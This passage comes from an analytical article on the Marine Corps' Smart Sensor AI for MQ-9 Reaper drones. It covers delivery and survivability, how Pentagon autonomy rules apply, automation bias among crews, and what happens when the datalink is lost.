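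The aircraft arrived more predictably. The Marines had fielded 12 of a planned 20 Reapers when Irwin spoke in 2024 and 18 when Duchene spoke in 2025. They received the last one in June 2025, completing a three-year purchase, according to NAVAIR's *U.S. Marine Corps receives final MQ-9A Reaper, concluding rapid delivery effort* (2025), so a shortage of aircraft could not explain any later delay to Smart Sensor.

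In September 2025 Irwin, who had given the more cautious forecast and was by then a colonel, took charge of the Navy office that manages these drones, as NAVAIR's *Multi-mission tactical UAS program welcomes new leadership* (2025) reports.

By December 2026, both Duchene's date and the scheduled end of the General Atomics contract had passed. That does not mean a Marine squadron has Smart Sensor, and none of the official statements described here confirms that one does. Irwin's estimated timeline still had years left.

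### Whether the Reaper can survive

A working Smart Sensor would be of little use on an aircraft that an enemy could easily shoot down. The Reaper is large and slow, with a 66-foot wingspan and a speed of 240 knots, according to Irwin's slides. It needs more than 13 minutes to fly 100 km, a distance that a missile travelling at one kilometre a second would cover in 100 seconds. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen with far fewer resources than China, had shot down several Reapers shortly before Duchene spoke in April 2025.

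Someone at the conference asked Duchene how the Reaper would survive a war against China or another adversary with advanced air defences. Duchene replied that the problem was not unique to the Reaper and that "we're all actively working that solution". Duchene is right that other aircraft face the same missiles, but named no specific protection, and a faster or less visible aircraft would have a better chance of surviving.

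Gen. Eric Smith, the Marine Corps commandant, had given slightly more detail in July 2024. He said the service was fitting Reapers with secret pods to counter enemy sensors and make the drones harder to detect, according to Army Recognition's *Marine Corps Enhances MQ-9 Reaper Drones with Furtive Capabilities* (2024). Because the pods are secret, outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

Officials often say that Smart Sensor is for "contested environments", a term that covers both jamming a drone's radio link and shooting at the drone. Onboard processing helps with jamming but doesn't stop a missile. Sensor autonomy doesn't steer the aircraft out of danger either, and the Marines had put platform autonomy aside.

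A shootdown would also destroy more information if the drone processed its video on board. Analysts keep whatever video a conventional Reaper sent before it was lost, but a drone with Smart Sensor might have sent them only selected clips. The rest would be lost with the aircraft, including anything the software had wrongly ignored.

The Marines could reduce the risk by keeping Reapers outside the range of enemy missiles and searching with radar, which can detect ships far beyond the cameras' useful range. But Smart Sensor relies on the cameras for closer looks, and they provide less detail from farther away, making it harder for software or a person to identify a ship.

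The CDAO aims to make Smart Sensor work on any suitable aircraft, which would let the military move the software to another drone if the Reaper proved too vulnerable. Engineers would still have to fit the computer into the new aircraft, connect it to different sensors and retest the system, since a model trained on one camera's pictures may perform worse on another's.

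## The argument over autonomy in surveillance

Most people who have publicly discussed Smart Sensor by name are building or buying it, and criticism of the project itself appears to be rare, perhaps because the public knows little about it. Critics and defenders of military AI have mostly argued about weapons, strike planning or intelligence work as a whole, so their arguments apply to Smart Sensor only where it works in a similar way.

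### Why surveillance looks like a safe use of autonomy

Aiming sensors is one of the less risky jobs the military could give to a machine, judged by the harm a mistake could do. If software points a camera at the wrong boat, the crew loses some time and can turn the camera back, but a missile it fires at the wrong boat may kill people.

Pentagon policy makes a similar distinction. Its main rules are in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires weapons with autonomous functions to leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, however autonomous, or any system that is not a weapon.

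But the Reaper can carry missiles, so the exclusion does not always apply to it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets on its own once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets an operator has selected, but its software may identify and track possible targets and point them out to the operator. That is close to what Smart Sensor is supposed to do. The table applies these definitions to three hypothetical Reapers.

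| Hypothetical Reaper | Likely category | Special approval by senior officials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unarmed, with software aiming the sensors | Outside the directive | Not required |
| Armed, with software pointing out possible targets and the crew selecting them | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Not required |
| Armed, with software selecting and attacking targets | Autonomous weapon system | Required before formal development and again before fielding, with a few exceptions |

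Neither the project's poster nor the Marine officers who have described Smart Sensor put it in one of these categories. The Marines mainly want their Reapers for jobs other than strikes, which suggests the first row. The JAIC originally planned to give the system to the Air Force, whose Reapers carry out strikes, which would suggest the second row.

The choice affects how much testing the directive requires. An armed Reaper in the second row would need realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, as well as controls that trained operators can readily understand. Developers would have to show that they could reprogram the AI quickly, and they would have to check that later changes had not damaged critical safety features. Duchene hopes that operators might one day repair an algorithm and reload it in flight, which would meet the demand for speed but leave very little time for the checks. The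 directive would not require these checks for an unarmed Reaper.

In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five principles, under which the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They cover the department's "AI capabilities" in general, so they should apply to Smart Sensor even on an unarmed aircraft. Reliable means that a system has well-defined uses and is tested within them, traceable means that the relevant staff can understand it, and governable means that people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

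The principles set no numerical standards. A detector that misses 1% of ships and one that misses 30% could both count as reliable if the department had tested them and defined their uses accordingly. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. That finding concerns Pentagon projects as a group and is not evidence that Smart Sensor fell short.

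The 2023 directive may not be in force much longer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to be public, although the department could have issued one without releasing it.

The update could loosen or tighten the rules. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for rigorous testing and systems that people can control. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress feared the administration would use the update to weaken safety protocols and human input.

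Some of the best-known objections to the directive concern autonomous weapons rather than surveillance. Human Rights Watch (2023), for example, called it "an inadequate response" to the risks of such weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic made the narrower point that the directive binds only the Defense Department and does not cover the CIA, which has also used Reapers. This limit matters for Smart Sensor because the CDAO wants it to work on any suitable aircraft, so the same software could fall under different rules if another agency adopted it.

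### How detection feeds targeting

The US military commonly divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" something is to establish exactly where it is, and to "target" it is to decide what to do about it and with which weapon. In the 2025 talk reported by DefenseScoop, Duchene said Smart Sensor would be critical to reducing the crew's workload as it works to "find, fix, track and target targets of interest", which are the first four steps. The project's poster also describes autonomously sending "targeting data" to other platforms.

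This language weakens the claim that surveillance is safe because the drone fires nothing. Suppose the software on an unarmed Reaper mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat and sends its position to a warship 200 km away. The warship's human commander decides to fire, but everything the commander knows about the boat came from the software. The directive would cover an armed Reaper that made the same mistake about a target for its own missile, but it would not cover the unarmed one.

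The words can also be read more innocently. Radar operators routinely call any object they detect a target, and a ship's position can be used to avoid a collision or send a patrol as well as to attack. Duchene was also talking about reducing the crew's work at each step, which is different from removing the crew.

Irwin gave the most reassuring account in the earlier DefenseScoop interview, saying the software would "not make decisions" but would "inform the aircrew on what's going on in the battlespace". But the software does decide where to look, as in the earlier example of the 40 boats. His statement is more persuasive as a claim about the use of force, because a crew member would receive the alert, examine it and choose what to do next.

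Duchene's description is compatible with this. The operator would still build the track and share it, so the information would pass through a person before reaching anyone else. On the poster, the aircraft communicates the data itself, so the disagreement is over whether anyone checks a detection before it leaves the drone. The poster dates from 2022 and describes the CDAO's ambitions for an autonomous aircraft, whereas the two officers described what the Marines hoped to use. The Marines may have chosen the more cautious design, but neither officer ruled out automatic transmission.

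Having the crew check the system's labels would help only if the crew had enough time and information to disagree. A sensor operator who receives a sharp picture of a boat can reject the label "missile boat", but one who receives only the label, a position and a confidence score can do little more than pass them on.

Several writers want the rules on autonomous weapons to cover the steps of an attack that come before anyone aims a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects the steps as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* takes a milder position and recommends clearer definitions. It points out that AI already performs or advises on these earlier steps, which challenges rules built around the weapon itself.

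Congress has considered a similar change. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would extend the directive to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. It specifically includes target development and recommendations to attack. The extended directive would probably cover Smart Sensor if other forces used its reports to build target lists. If the crew only received an alert that a boat had appeared, it would be harder to decide whether the directive applied, since almost any intelligence can influence a later decision.

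Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the draft would be a "big change". Clark was mainly concerned with AI that plans strikes. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who can catch one another's mistakes. An AI planner's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Smart Sensor's task is much narrower, and an operator can check a label against a picture more easily than a human planner can reconstruct how software chose a target and a weapon.

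Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supported congressional oversight but warned against controls so tight that the military misses opportunities. He also expected restrictions to be difficult to loosen quickly enough as the technology improved. The bill was still open to change in late October 2026, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include protections.

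### Whether people can check what the machine selects

All of this gives the person who reviews the machine's reports a lot of responsibility. People tend to rely too heavily on automated systems, either by accepting wrong answers or by failing to notice what the system has missed, which psychologists call automation bias.

*Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems* (2020), by Maj. Mariko Hart, discusses how this could happen in work very similar to Smart Sensor's. The paper is about the Sensing Grid, a planned Air Force network of sensors and AI tools. It mentions the Agile Condor pod but not Smart Sensor.

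One of Hart's examples came from an interview with David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University. In the example, a sensor highlights unusual objects or activity, an analyst reports one of them, and a commander orders an airstrike on it. If this happens often enough, the people involved may start to treat the sensor as a threat detector, although it still detects only unusual things and nobody has tested whether it can identify threats.

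Smart Sensor could encourage the same habit. A crew that asked for an alert about every fast boat might begin to assume that fast boats are hostile after weeks of hunting smugglers or attackers.

Hart relied on published research and interviews and did not run an experiment, so the example shows how the habit could develop but not how common it is. If the effect is large enough, better software can lead to more missed errors. In a hypothetical case, 5% of a system's alerts are wrong and an attentive crew catches 80% of those errors, so 1% of all alerts are wrong and get through. Engineers then halve the error rate to 2.5%, but the crew sees fewer mistakes, relaxes and catches only 40% of them, so 1.5% of alerts are wrong and get through. Tests of the software alone therefore cannot establish how well a crew would perform with it.

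In a useful experiment, researchers would give one group of crews the full video from recorded missions and another group only the software's selections. They would plant known errors, count how many each group caught, and repeat the test after the crews had used the system for several weeks. Neither Hart nor the project's poster reports such a test.

Even perfectly sceptical operators, who could question a false alert on the screen, would have trouble noticing a boat that the software never showed them. Hart warned that moving analysts away from the original data makes deception harder to spot, and that an enemy might manipulate an image so that the software overlooks an object.

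The drone could send down a random sample of the footage that its software had rejected. This would help measure how much relevant video the software misses, but it would rarely help a particular mission. In the earlier example of a 20-hour flight, the software missed 2.4 minutes of relevant video. A 1% sample of the rejected footage would last nearly 12 minutes and contain, on average, only about 1.4 seconds of what the software missed. Over 100 similar flights, analysts would have more than 19 hours of sampled video with about 2.4 relevant minutes in it. That might be enough to estimate the software's miss rate, but by then the intelligence from most of those flights would be old.

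Defenders of automation can fairly reply that people miss things too. Analysts already have more video than they can watch, and Irwin wanted alerts so that operators would not have to be "staring at one screen the whole time". A crew with Smart Sensor should therefore be compared with a tired crew without it.

This reply is strong for ordinary surveillance, such as searching a large area of empty water, but weaker against an enemy who studies the system. A tired operator may miss one boat and notice the next identical one, but software that cannot recognise a particular kind of boat may miss it every time. An enemy who discovered this weakness could keep exploiting it.

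Hart regarded AI as a powerful tool that the Air Force should integrate carefully. Hart recommended training analysts in the fundamentals of their work, designing software that lets them question and adjust its analysis, and considering carefully where to separate people from the sensors' output. Hart also warned against cutting analysts' jobs in expectation of savings. That warning is in tension with the Marines' plans, since they want the software partly because Reapers need so many people.

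### What changes when the link fails

An operator who doubts the automation can ask for more video, take over the camera or switch the automation off, but only while the link to the drone works. If the link fails, the drone must rely on the instructions it already has. Smart Sensor would also be most valuable during such an outage, because operators could not aim the camera themselves.

The directive treats jamming and poor communications as possible causes of weapon failure. If a weapon it covers cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, the weapon must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Without a communications link, it would have to stop. Smart Sensor is supposed to continue when it loses its link, which is reasonable because stopping could mean losing sight of a ship, and filming a ship does not directly injure anyone.

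A link outage is hard to reconcile with the demand for human control. The White House memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, and a crew can do neither while the link is down. The crew can only set limits beforehand, such as the area to search, the objects to follow and when the software must stop.

The greater danger may come after the link returns. A crew might lose contact while following a white truck, and the drone might report half an hour later that it still has the truck in view. If the truck had passed 20 similar vehicles in that time, and the software had a 2% chance of confusing them at each encounter, there would be about a 33% chance that it had switched to the wrong truck at least once. The crew couldn't detect the error from the live picture, which would still show a white truck in the reported position. To check,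 they would need pictures from those encounters, and someone would have to review them before anyone acted on the track.

The Marines' decision to put off platform autonomy limits both the risk and the benefit. When no one is flying the aircraft, it keeps to a preplanned route, and its sensors can follow a target only while that route keeps the target within range. Software that could also steer the Reaper could follow a ship for much longer, but it could also continue a mistaken track much further beyond the last point where a person checked it.

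Advocates of autonomous weapons also point to jamming. A War on the Rocks article defending the directive cites the war in Ukraine, where electronic warfare disrupted remotely piloted systems, as evidence that AI-enabled weapons are necessary. The same reasoning could lead the military from a drone that watches without its crew to one that attacks without it. However, the stakes are very different, and accepting autonomous surveillance does not require accepting autonomous attacks.

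Policy is part of what separates autonomous surveillance from autonomous attack. Just Security cites the Altius, an Anduril drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its operator must still approve an attack. Neither the Smart Sensor poster nor the Marine officers describe any connection between the Brain and a Reaper's missiles. If engineers added one that let the software select and attack targets during an outage, the Reaper would become an autonomous weapon system under the 2023 directive and would normally need senior approval before the military could field it.
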